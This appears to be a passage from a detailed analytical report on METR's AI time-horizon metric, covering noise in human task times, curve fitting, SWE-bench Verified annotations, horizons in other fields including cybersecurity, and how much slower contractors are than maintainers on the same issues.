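METR's method treats each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in these times through to the horizons and the trend, which made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, consistent with the expectation that dropping them makes tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

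The doubling time barely changed. Even the correction for failures matters little, because if it raised the oldest model's horizon by 28% and the newest one's by 47%, the ratio between them would grow by 15%, or a fifth of one doubling. It would be more serious if stronger people did the harder tasks, which has not been tested, because that could change the slope.

In March 2026 METR published its own study of the assumptions behind the horizons and tried to measure the noise in the human times. It compared the times of different people who had completed the same task, and about 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length. Averaging four successful attempts reduces that factor to about 1.6. METR also checked researchers' estimates for tasks that baseliners later completed, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

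Even random errors in human completion times inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose times are too high. A model that completes a task listed at 20 hours gets credit for 20 hours even if the task really takes 10. The problem has grown as models have become able to do longer tasks because, as Cotra points out, the human times for those tasks are more often guesses.

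METR can't remove the noise from its task lengths without knowing the true lengths, but it can add more noise and measure the effect. It made 200 copies of the data at each noise level, multiplied the task lengths by random factors, and refitted the horizons. It then extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while estimates for models before Opus 4.5 changed little.

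This estimate is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%. In a simpler check, counting every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%. Still, if the corrected value for Opus 4.6 is right and o3's horizon is unchanged, the doubling time between the two models rises from 115 days to 154. Noise in the times of long tasks could therefore explain a good part of the recent speed-up, though 154 days is still shorter than the long-run doubling time.

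This correction has the opposite effect to the one for failed attempts. METR left those attempts out of its analysis, which makes long tasks look too short, whereas noise makes the longest tasks look too long. The net effect on the recent trend could be in either direction, and better timing of long tasks would do more to settle it than further analysis of the existing data.

The choice of curve can also distort the trend, even with perfect human times. Until March 3, 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made growth look faster than it was. Correcting the mistake cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all models best predicted results on task families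 left out of the fit.

### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

Even exact human times would not remove the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian found it by separating human time from difficulty with item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In their fuller model, the log-odds that AI system j completes task i are

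α_j − βθ_i

where α_j is the system's ability, θ_i is the task's difficulty and β is the same for all systems. Where METR's method in effect uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian let the average difficulty follow a spline, a flexible smooth curve. Individual tasks and families of similar tasks can be easier or harder than the curve implies.

They tested this by hiding about a fifth of the 79 task families at a time and predicting the results on them. On all 12 measures of accuracy, the new model did better than a version of METR's method that uses one steepness for all systems. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the spline is nearly flat.

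A horizon is hard to pin down when success rates change little with task length. Suppose a system completes 52% of 4-minute tasks and 48% of 20-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is somewhere in between, but it would rise to 20 minutes if the success rate were two percentage points higher at every task length, and fall to 4 minutes if the rate were two points lower. A fivefold difference in the horizon can therefore reflect a very small difference in ability.

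Time spent reading instructions may partly explain the flat stretch, although Nguyen and Fithian did not test this. If reading takes 25% to 75% of a 10-minute task, the work itself takes 2.5 to 7.5 minutes. Tasks with the same recorded length can therefore involve quite different amounts of work. Timing the reading and the work separately would show how much of the flat stretch this explains.

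## Repeating the measurement on SWE-bench Verified and other benchmarks

Most of the evidence so far comes from METR's own tasks. To see whether the trend is specific to those tasks, Kwa and colleagues repeated their method on SWE-bench Verified, where other people chose the tasks and estimated the human times. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but they doubled in about half the time. The most likely reason is that the human times for the easiest tasks are too short, though few measurements support this.

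### How annotators estimated the times

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, with three checking each task. The screening removed 68% of the tasks, mostly for vague descriptions or unfair tests.

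The same developers made the time annotations. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked how long an experienced engineer with a few hours in the codebase would need to understand the problem, find a solution and write the code, and offered four ranges to choose from. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, give the share of tasks in each range and the average number of lines changed in the golden patch, the fix that the maintainers actually merged:

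| Estimated time | OpenAI's example | Share of tasks | Lines changed | Length METR assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Adding some assertions to a function | 39% | 5 | 3.9 minutes |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs some thought | 52% | 14 | 30 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting a function or editing several files | 8% | 50 | 120 minutes |
| Over 4 hours | An obscure issue that needs a lot of research | Three tasks | Over 100 (in OpenAI's example) | 480 minutes |

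The rising line counts suggest that the annotators put the tasks in roughly the right order, but their estimates could still be too short. They had read the merged pull request and seen the golden patch before they estimated the time. Someone who has just read a five-line fix can easily underestimate how long it would take to find it. The estimates also assume that the engineer succeeds, although OpenAI expects typical engineers to fail some of the tasks.

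The last column gives the length Kwa and colleagues assigned to each range, which is the geometric mean of its two ends. For the range from one to four hours, this is √(60 × 240) = 120 minutes. The top range has no upper end, so they chose 16 hours, which makes little difference because the range contains only three tasks. The 3.9 minutes for the lowest range implies a lower end of one minute. More than 90% of the tasks are therefore assigned a length of either 3.9 or 30 minutes.

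### A trend twice as steep

Kwa and colleagues took the results of six models from SWE-bench's public records and fitted the usual curves. The 50% horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The six models had these horizons:

| Model | Released | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.56 minutes | 1.18 minutes |
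| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.42 minutes | 0.83 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.17 minutes | 5.96 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | June 2024 | 18.22 minutes | 5.91 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 28.98 minutes | 16.88 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.21 minutes | 51.21 minutes |

Claude 3 Opus's horizon is nearly eight times shorter on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks, while o1's is somewhat longer on SWE-bench Verified. In the nine months between the two models, the horizon grew sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified.

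Regressing the logarithms of these horizons on release date gives doubling times of about 70 days for SWE-bench Verified and 155 days for METR's tasks, so the gap remains when both trends use the same models. This calculation is not Kwa and colleagues' own. Leaving out the two weakest models narrows the gap, with doubling times of 70 and 113 days.

The two shortest horizons are extrapolations, because no task in the benchmark has an assigned length below 3.9 minutes. Claude 3 Opus's horizon of 0.83 minutes means only that the model failed well over half of the easiest tasks.

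### What the timed attempts showed

Kwa and colleagues think the annotators underestimated the easy tasks much more than the hard ones. To check, they had baseliners do six of the tasks. The four labeled under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the assigned length. The two labeled one to four hours took between two and three hours, averaging 131.6 minutes, close to the assigned 120. Because the error depends on task length, it changes the measured growth rate.

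Suppose one model's 50% horizon equals the length of the easiest tasks, and the horizon of a model released a year later equals the length of the one-to-four-hour tasks. The estimated growth rate then depends on the times assigned to those tasks:

| Easiest tasks | One-to-four-hour tasks | Doublings in the year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 minutes | 120 minutes | 4.9 | 74 days |
| 15 minutes | 120 minutes | 3 | 122 days |
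| 32.9 minutes | 131.6 minutes | 2 | 183 days |

The bottom row uses the baseliners' times, which make the doubling time about two and a half times as long, more than enough to close the gap between the two benchmarks.

However, this correction is hard to apply. Assigning 32.9 minutes to the easiest tasks would make them longer than those in the next range, which are assigned 30 minutes. The models solve the easiest tasks more often, so longer tasks would then appear easier in the fit. The tasks in the second range presumably also take longer than their assigned 30 minutes, but METR did not time any of them.

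Baseliners may need about half an hour to find their way around unfamiliar code, whatever the task. Adding 29 minutes to each assigned length gives 33, 59 and 149 minutes for the first three ranges, which restores the order and roughly matches the measured times. The engineer the annotators imagined had already spent a few hours in the codebase and wouldn't need this half hour. If so, the annotators' estimates may be fairly accurate for that engineer, while the baseliners' times also include learning the code.

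Brand and Denain object that six tasks are too few for strong conclusions and that METR does not specify how well the baseliners knew the repositories. The four times for easy tasks also vary tenfold. A standard 95% interval for their geometric mean, calculated on the logarithms, runs from 6 minutes to 3 hours. Even 6 minutes is longer than the assigned 3.9 minutes, so the assigned length is probably too short. But if the true figure were 6 minutes, correcting it would explain only a small part of the gap.

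### Other reasons for fast growth

Contamination could also make the trend steeper, but only if newer models have seen more of the solutions or remember them better. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and their solutions have been public for years. When OpenAI released the benchmark, it acknowledged that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains why OpenAI later dropped it. Training on similar issues, with tests to grade the answers, would also steepen the trend if developers did more of it over time.

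The scaffolds are another possible cause. METR ran most models on its own tasks with nearly the same scaffold, whereas SWE-bench's public records contain results from many different ones. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier version of the benchmark, OpenAI cites scores for GPT-4 ranging from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. If the older models' results came from early scaffolds, some of the apparent progress in models came from better scaffolds.

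The six-model comparison fits METR's explanation better than contamination. If the labels are wrong, the weak models' horizons should be too short, and the two weakest are indeed seven to eight times shorter than on METR's tasks. If newer models benefit from contamination, their horizons should be too long, but o1's is only 1.3 times its horizon on METR's tasks. The comparison isn't decisive, because if unfamiliar code adds half an hour to every task, o1's corrected horizon would be about 80 minutes, twice its horizon on METR's tasks. Contamination or targeted training could account for some of that difference.

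All of these explanations imply that 70 days is too short a doubling time. SWE-bench Verified therefore gives no reason to think that horizons grow more slowly on real open-source issues, but it is a poor guide to whether they grow faster, or by how much. It also covers a narrow range of work. Brand and Denain report that about 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and that nearly half come from Django, a web framework.

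### Working out task lengths from the models' results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, avoided the annotators' estimates by inferring task lengths from which models solve which tasks. They used item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian did, with this formula for the chance that model j completes task i:

P = σ(a_i(θ_j − b_i))

Here θ_j is the model's ability, b_i is the task's difficulty, and a_i is how sharply success on that task depends on ability. When ability equals difficulty, the model's chance of success is one half.

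These difficulties have no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues calibrated them with METR's human times. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a task about 2.26 times as long, and difficulty explained 81% of the variance in the logarithm of human time. Liu and colleagues could then convert difficulty into minutes for tasks that nobody had timed. For instance, they would predict that a task two units harder than a 10-minute task takes 51 minutes.

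Their predicted lengths for SWE-bench Verified mostly fall between one minute and one hour, with a peak around 4 to 15 minutes. The predictions rise with each step up in the annotators' time ranges, and they match those ranges better than estimates made by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro from the task descriptions do.

A peak at 4 to 15 minutes seems to contradict METR's finding that even the easiest tasks take baseliners about half an hour, but both results could be right if SWE-bench issues are unusually easy for models given how long they take a newcomer. The method measures difficulty for models, so it predicts a short length for any issue that is easy for them. Familiar code, memorized fixes and training on similar problems could all make an issue easier for models, and the method cannot distinguish between these causes.

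Liu and colleagues combined several benchmarks and estimated that horizons double about every six months. They estimated a horizon of about two hours for the best models of late 2025, whereas METR measured about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The two methods therefore agree much more closely on how fast horizons are growing than on how long they are.

The agreement is less independent than it seems, because any error in METR's human times carries over into the calibration, and the results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come only from METR's tasks. The later part of the trend is a better test. Liu and colleagues used no METR results for models released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), so any growth measured from then on comes from the other benchmarks.

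### Nine benchmarks from different fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) extends the comparison beyond software. It uses nine existing benchmarks with published scores, including ones for mathematics, science questions, computer use and self-driving cars.

Fitting a horizon normally requires success rates for tasks of different lengths, but many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage. METR then fixed the steepness β at 0.6, roughly its average on METR's own tasks. It also added a term c for lucky guesses to the usual logistic formula:

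p = c + (1 − c)σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

The value of c is 1/n for a question with n answer choices and zero for most open questions. For any horizon h, the average of p over all tasks is the predicted overall score. METR adjusted h until the predicted score matched the real one.

SWE-bench Verified makes a convenient example. With the shares and assigned lengths in the first table, and no guessing, the formula gives these scores:

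| Horizon | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 34% |
| 30 minutes | 61% |
| 2 hours | 81% |
| 4 hours | 88% |
| 8 hours | 93% |

GPT-4o scored 33% with the best scaffold that OpenAI tried, which implies a horizon just under 6 minutes, close to Kwa and colleagues' 5.96 minutes. Near the top of the scale, small differences in score produce large differences in the horizon. Doubling the horizon from 4 hours to 8 adds only five percentage points to the score, and Brand and Denain estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty. METR also warns of large errors when a horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

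The assumed steepness can also distort the trend. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, success falls much more sharply with task length than the assumed β of 0.6 implies. A given rise in the score then corresponds to a smaller rise in the horizon, so the shortcut exaggerates growth. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut's estimates are usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two.

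The human times are often rougher than those for SWE-bench Verified:

| Benchmark | Content | Source of human times |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | Average of two experts' times |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | One METR researcher's attempts at 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | Harder competition mathematics | Assumed division of a three-hour exam among 15 questions |
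| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems | The same researcher's typical times while preparing for job interviews |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer from screen images | Length of human demonstrations, adjusted for failures |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving | Driving without human intervention | Distance driven, at assumed speeds |

The self-driving horizon is calculated from the average driving time between interventions. If the risk of an intervention is constant, the car has a 50% chance of driving for about 69% (ln 2) of that average time without one. An average of one hour therefore gives a horizon of about 42 minutes.

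A horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for the models. METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half the models. A β below 0.25 means that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. Video-MME, which asks questions about videos, failed this check when METR used video length as the human time. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of the questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would put the model's horizon above 1,000 minutes, longer than any video in the benchmark. Part of the problem is that people don't have to watch a whole video to answer a question about it.

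METR reported a median doubling time of about four months across the nine benchmarks, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months, in an announcement quoted in Orban (2025), *Jolting hypothesis confirmed*. Software, mathematics and science questions had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Computer use was improving at a similar rate, but its horizons were much shorter and about two years behind. Self-driving improved most slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months according to METR's full write-up. METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

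Doubling times vary widely around the median. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 2.5 months grows nearly 800-fold, while one that doubles every 17 months grows less than threefold. If automating a job requires skills from both fast and slow fields, the slower ones could determine when the job is automated.

The choice of benchmarks probably favors fast growth, because people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that these benchmarks hardly test. METR again used OpenAI's time annotations for SWE-bench Verified, so the likely error in the easiest range affects this study too.

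### Cybersecurity

Later researchers repeated the measurement in cybersecurity, where competitions provide human times. In capture-the-flag contests, teams break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, and organizers record when the first team succeeds. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) estimated the lengths of other tasks mainly from these first-solve times. Peters's follow-up, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), reported that the best models had a 50% horizon of only six minutes and that the horizon doubled about every five months.

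First-solve times come from the fastest team in a large field, and several people may have worked in parallel, so these times are much shorter than a typical expert would need. Peters acknowledged that this could largely explain why the horizons were so far below METR's.

Peters then co-founded Lyptus Research, which repeated the study in 2026 with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours, and horizons doubled every 9.8 months for models since 2019 and every 5.7 months for models since 2024.

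Between the two studies, the measured horizon rose 30-fold in about eight months. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, it would have risen less than threefold. Most of the remaining factor of about ten, equal to about two years of growth on METR's long-run trend, presumably comes from changes in the tasks, the human times and the way the researchers ran the models. Even so, the estimated doubling times for recent models are similar, at 5 and 5.7 months, so the change of method seems to have had little effect on the growth rate.

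The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a separate estimate with its own tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses times measured on human experts for more than a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. It reports 80% horizons and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. In February 2026, AISI estimated that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. On a similar basis, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results.

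Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, so a few new models can change the result considerably. Leaving any single model out of the February data still gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, but this test cannot account for models that don't exist yet. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend.

The token limit keeps the models comparable but shortens their time horizons. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the limit may also hide some of the growth in horizons. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Even with it, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and AISI has only a few human completion times for those tasks.

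## Maintainers and contractors timed on the same issues

Contractors took half an hour over SWE-bench fixes that should have taken a few minutes, and METR could not tell how much of that time they spent learning unfamiliar code. Another experiment in the March 2025 paper timed maintainers and contractors on the same real issues from METR's own codebase. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. Time horizons therefore seem to compare agents with capable people who are new to the codebase, and a horizon of one hour may correspond to only five minutes of an experienced maintainer's work.

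### Six tasks from an internal repository

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from an internal METR repository. No model could have seen the fixes in training. The published examples involve plotting success curves and resampling results, so the repository probably held the code for the time horizon analysis. One issue described two unrelated pieces of work, so they split it, which made six tasks in total. All were jobs that METR's staff needed done. Unlike SWE-bench Verified, the set included issues that automatic tests could not check.

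METR recorded how long the repository's maintainers took over each task, and it has contractors' times for four of them. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and o1 tried all six, 5 to 12 times each. Maintainers then graded the solutions as if they were reviewing pull requests:

- 0 if the solution was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite
- 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging
- 0.75 if they had small quibbles but could merge it
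- 1 if they could merge it as it stood

The last three columns of the table give each model's average grade:

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's grade | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 min | no time | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
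| Issue 10 | 20 min | no time | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Issue 1 was a crash in a plotting script. The script tried to save a file in a folder that did not exist, and the issue included the error message with the file's path. The fix was to create the folder, which o1 managed reliably.

Issue 8 reads, almost in full, "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." Bootstrapping means repeating an analysis on random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies. A maintainer knows which weights METR uses, where the code applies them and what the resampling step should do with them, but a newcomer has to work this out first. The contractor spent nearly two hours on the issue, and the solution still needed changes before a maintainer could merge it.

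Issue 11 was one of the quickest tasks for maintainers, who needed less than five minutes to write simple comments in ten Python files. A contractor took more than an hour and a half, and none of the models' 31 attempts produced anything a maintainer would merge. GPT-4o's average score of 0.02 corresponds to a single attempt graded 0.25. Language models write fluent comments, so the difficulty was presumably knowing what to put in them.

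### What the contractors and the models lacked

The contractors often did not know the tools and techniques used in the codebase, and asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (a tool for managing data and the steps that process it) or "what is bootstrapping again?" The models consistently knew such things but had trouble with the larger context of a working codebase.

The 5- to 18-fold gap between maintainers and contractors reflects differences in expertise as well as context, which is the usual explanation. Context is insiders' knowledge, but many outside experts know DVC, a public tool, so a contractor who has to look it up lacks expertise rather than context. The gap may also reflect a difference in ability, because METR had selected its staff for this kind of work.

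Expertise alone can make a large difference to how long a task takes. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, describes a short script for processing a data file. An experienced data scientist might write it in a few minutes, while someone more junior might need 15 to 30, although neither has seen the file before.

Knowing the codebase also helps people judge solutions. When METR had maintainers and contractors grade the same kind of submissions, different maintainers' grades correlated at 88% to 91%, while contractors' grades correlated at only 50% to 60%. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes per submission, compared with 8 for contractors. Repeating the experiment on a large scale would therefore take many hours from maintainers, whose time is the hardest to get.

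### Whose time predicts the agents' success

Kwa and colleagues found that maintainers' times were a poor guide to the models' results, while contractors' times were reasonably consistent with them. A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows the size of the difference. It uses METR's success curve with a steepness of 0.6 per doubling and the models' horizons on the main suite, which were 9, 29 and 39 minutes. The figures are averages over the four tasks that both groups did:

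| Model | Success predicted from maintainers' times | Success predicted from contractors' times | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

Grades include partial credit, so they are not quite success rates. Even so, the success rates predicted from contractors' times are within about ten percentage points of the grades for every model, while those predicted from maintainers' times are far too high.

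The contractors' times do not predict which tasks a model will solve. The contractor took only 15% longer on Issue 11 than on Issue 1, yet o1 nearly always solved Issue 1 and never solved Issue 11. Since contractors and models struggled for different reasons, the match in the averages may be partly luck.

The match also rests on very few tasks. Running a model more often on the same task adds little, because o1 did well on two tasks and scored zero on every attempt at the other four. If maintainers' times were the right measure, o1 should have solved about four of the six. But if the tasks are independent, it would still solve two or fewer about 6% of the time. The other two models add little evidence because models tend to fail the same tasks.

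The curve probably also makes the prediction from maintainers' times too high. It gives o1 an 86% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 56% chance of completing a 30-minute one. But Fithian found that tasks in this range are almost equally hard for AI systems, so the true chance for a five-minute task is probably below 86%. Using a lower figure would bring the prediction closer to what o1 achieved.

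People graded these solutions, whereas programs score those in the main suite. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole, which the next section covers. Strict grading cannot explain much here, however, because a solution with small flaws would have scored 0.25 or 0.75, and o1's failures all scored zero.

The experiment makes it likely that these agents were closer to newcomers than to maintainers, but it cannot show that they were exactly as good as the contractors.

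### Converting a horizon into maintainers' time

The four ratios of contractors' to maintainers' times are 16.2, 5.7, 13.8 and 18.6, with a geometric mean of about 12.4. On issues like METR's, an agent with a one-hour horizon would thus succeed half the time on work that takes a maintainer about five minutes (60 / 12.4). An eight-hour horizon would correspond to about 39 minutes.

For an agent to have a one-hour horizon in maintainers' time, its usual horizon would have to be 12.4 hours. Getting from one hour to 12.4 takes 3.6 doublings, because 2 to the power 3.6 is about 12. The table shows how long that takes at the long-run rate and at the rate reported in November 2026, with the smallest and largest measured gaps for comparison:

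| Gap | 60-minute horizon in maintainers' time | Doublings | Delay at 207 days per doubling | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 11 minutes | 2.5 | 17 months | 9 months |
| 12.4 | 5 minutes | 3.6 | 25 months | 13 months |
| 18.6 | 3 minutes | 4.2 | 29 months | 15 months |

The best models' horizons passed one hour between o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025, and METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The actual delay was therefore 10 to 14 months, if the gap of 12.4 still applied by then and the noisy estimate for Opus 4.6 is right.

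The gap is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval calculated from the logarithms of the four ratios runs from 5 to 29. The contractor on Issue 8 never reached a version that a maintainer would merge, so the true ratio for that task is higher than 5.7. Leaving that task out raises the geometric mean to 16. The contractor on part 2 of Issue 9 did a slightly different version of the task, but leaving that pair out hardly changes the result. The maintainers' times also look rounded. If a recorded five minutes was really three or seven, the ratio for that task would be substantially wrong.

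Even the low end of the interval is more than twice the factor of 2.3 ErnestScribbler calculated for a systematic error in the baseliners' times.

All four pairs come from one repository, and repositories differ a lot. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) analyzed how long pull requests in public repositories stayed open before someone merged or closed them. Differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in coding agents' requests. In the same repositories, the variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' requests as for people's (95% interval 1.41 to 2.18). Rejections showed the same pattern. This result makes it risky to apply one codebase's ratio to others, although the time a request stays open is not the time the work takes. A small research group's analysis code may depend more on unwritten knowledge than a large open-source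 project with public documentation does.

On its page of current horizons, METR gives no larger or later measurement of the gap.

### Which people are the right comparison

*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that METR should have drawn a stronger conclusion from its experiment. Most software development requires a lot of context, which the people who do it have had time to acquire, so predictions of when AI will automate programming jobs should compare agents with these people. METR's main suite uses tasks that need little context, which is fair to contractors and agents but leaves out an advantage that employees have in real jobs. The post recommends using tasks that require as much context as an ordinary programming job and timing people who already have that context.

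METR's criterion for choosing baseliners partly supports this argument. Rein explains in the AXRP interview that timing random people would not be useful, because they don't do these tasks in the real world. METR wants people who would naturally do the work, so that a horizon translates directly into practice. For issues in an established repository, those people are usually its maintainers. Rein also says that METR wants to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of steps a task requires. A maintainer's time may also measure that better, because maintainers spend less time looking things up.

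The choice matters when someone decides whether to use an agent. Suppose a maintainer could do a task in m minutes, needs r minutes to review the agent's solution, and does the task personally if the agent fails. If p is the agent's chance of success, the maintainer saves time only if:

p × m > r

At the average review time of 3.5 minutes, an agent must succeed more than 70% of the time to be worth using on a five-minute issue. For a 20-minute issue, 18% is enough. Kwa and colleagues note that easy issues are quicker to review, so the real threshold for a five-minute issue is probably lower. But the calculation leaves out the model's cost and the time spent writing instructions and waiting. An agent that solves "81-minute tasks" may save a maintainer almost no time if the maintainer can do those tasks in five minutes. This would fit METR's earlier trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced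 developers down by 20% (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

However, a contractor's time is the better measure when the alternative is hiring someone new, or when a project is new and nobody has context yet. The maintainers in this experiment were also not typical employees. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would offset some of their lack of context. The gap between contractors and average employees could therefore be well below a factor of 12.

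In a January 2026 note, METR lists the lack of context among the tasks' limitations, but answers such objections by pointing to the slope of the trend. According to the original paper, even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would lead in under a decade to agents that can do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

This is a good defense of the long-run forecast, which a 12-fold gap delays by about two years. It is weaker for forecasts of the next year or two, because even at the faster rate the delay is 13 months. It also depends on the gap staying the same as tasks get longer.

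### Whether the gap stays constant

The contractors' times varied much less than the maintainers'. Three tasks took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 69 to 93, while the 20-minute task took a contractor at least 113. If the gap were always 12-fold, the 20-minute task would take a contractor about four hours. If contractors instead needed a fixed 80 extra minutes to learn the code and tools, the short tasks would take them 85 minutes and the long one 100, which is closer to the measured times. This is weak evidence because the contractor did not finish the long task, but the timed SWE-bench tasks show a similar pattern, with a large gap on the easiest tasks and almost none on the longer ones.

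The two assumptions give very different results for long horizons:

| Horizon in contractors' time | Maintainers' time if the gap is 12.4-fold | Maintainers' time if newcomers lose 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 5 hours | 24 minutes | 3.7 hours |
| 12 hours | 58 minutes | 10.7 hours |
| 40 hours | 3.2 hours | 38.7 hours |

If contractors lose a fixed amount of time on each issue, the gap between their times and maintainers' times almost disappears at 40 hours. Horizons would also grow faster when measured in maintainers' time. Growth from 2 to 40 hours in contractors' time is 4.3 doublings, but the same growth in maintainers' time, from 40 minutes to 38.7 hours, is 5.9. A doubling time of 3.6 months in contractors' time would therefore be 2.7 months in maintainers' time.

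A fixed loss of 80 minutes is surely too optimistic for long projects, which involve more of the codebase and more decisions that depend on the organization's plans. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate that onboarding takes from a few weeks to more than a year. They chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees start to be productive after about a month, so an agent that can do month-long tasks might be able to acquire context as an employee does. If learning the codebase takes a month, a newcomer needs two months for a project that would take an insider one, a gap of one doubling.

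If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one working month in July 2027, measured in contractors' time. Measured in maintainers' time, it would get there in the autumn of 2027 if contractors take twice as long as maintainers, and in August 2028 if they take 12.4 times as long. Choosing between these dates would require timing insiders and newcomers on tasks much longer than 20 minutes.

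The gap could also shrink because agents can read background material far faster than people can. Employees learn from chat threads, emails, meetings, plans and earlier issues, and METR's agents had none of these. Samuel Albanie, commenting on METR's paper, calls this unused information a "context overhang". He expects companies to overcome the obstacles to giving agents this material, mainly security and formats designed for people, because the economic benefit is large. Horizons would then rise sharply at first and more smoothly afterwards, as agents gained most of what people gain from onboarding.

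Context is easier to supply when it is written down. An agent can learn how a codebase fits together by reading it, and the issue tracker often records past bugs. The organization's priorities may exist only in people's heads, so being able to read more would not help. Access to the code was also not enough for the models of 2024, which failed Issue 11 even though its ten files were presumably available to them.

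Newer models may not be better at learning an unfamiliar codebase, even though horizons have grown, because METR measured most of that growth on self-contained tasks. Contractors' times would remain a good guide to a model's success if it improved equally at both kinds of work, but its results would move closer to what maintainers' times predict if it improved faster at learning codebases. Running current models on the same six tasks might not show which has happened, because METR has since put its analysis code on GitHub. That code may include the fixes, so the models could have trained on them.

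## What maintainers say of patches that pass the tests

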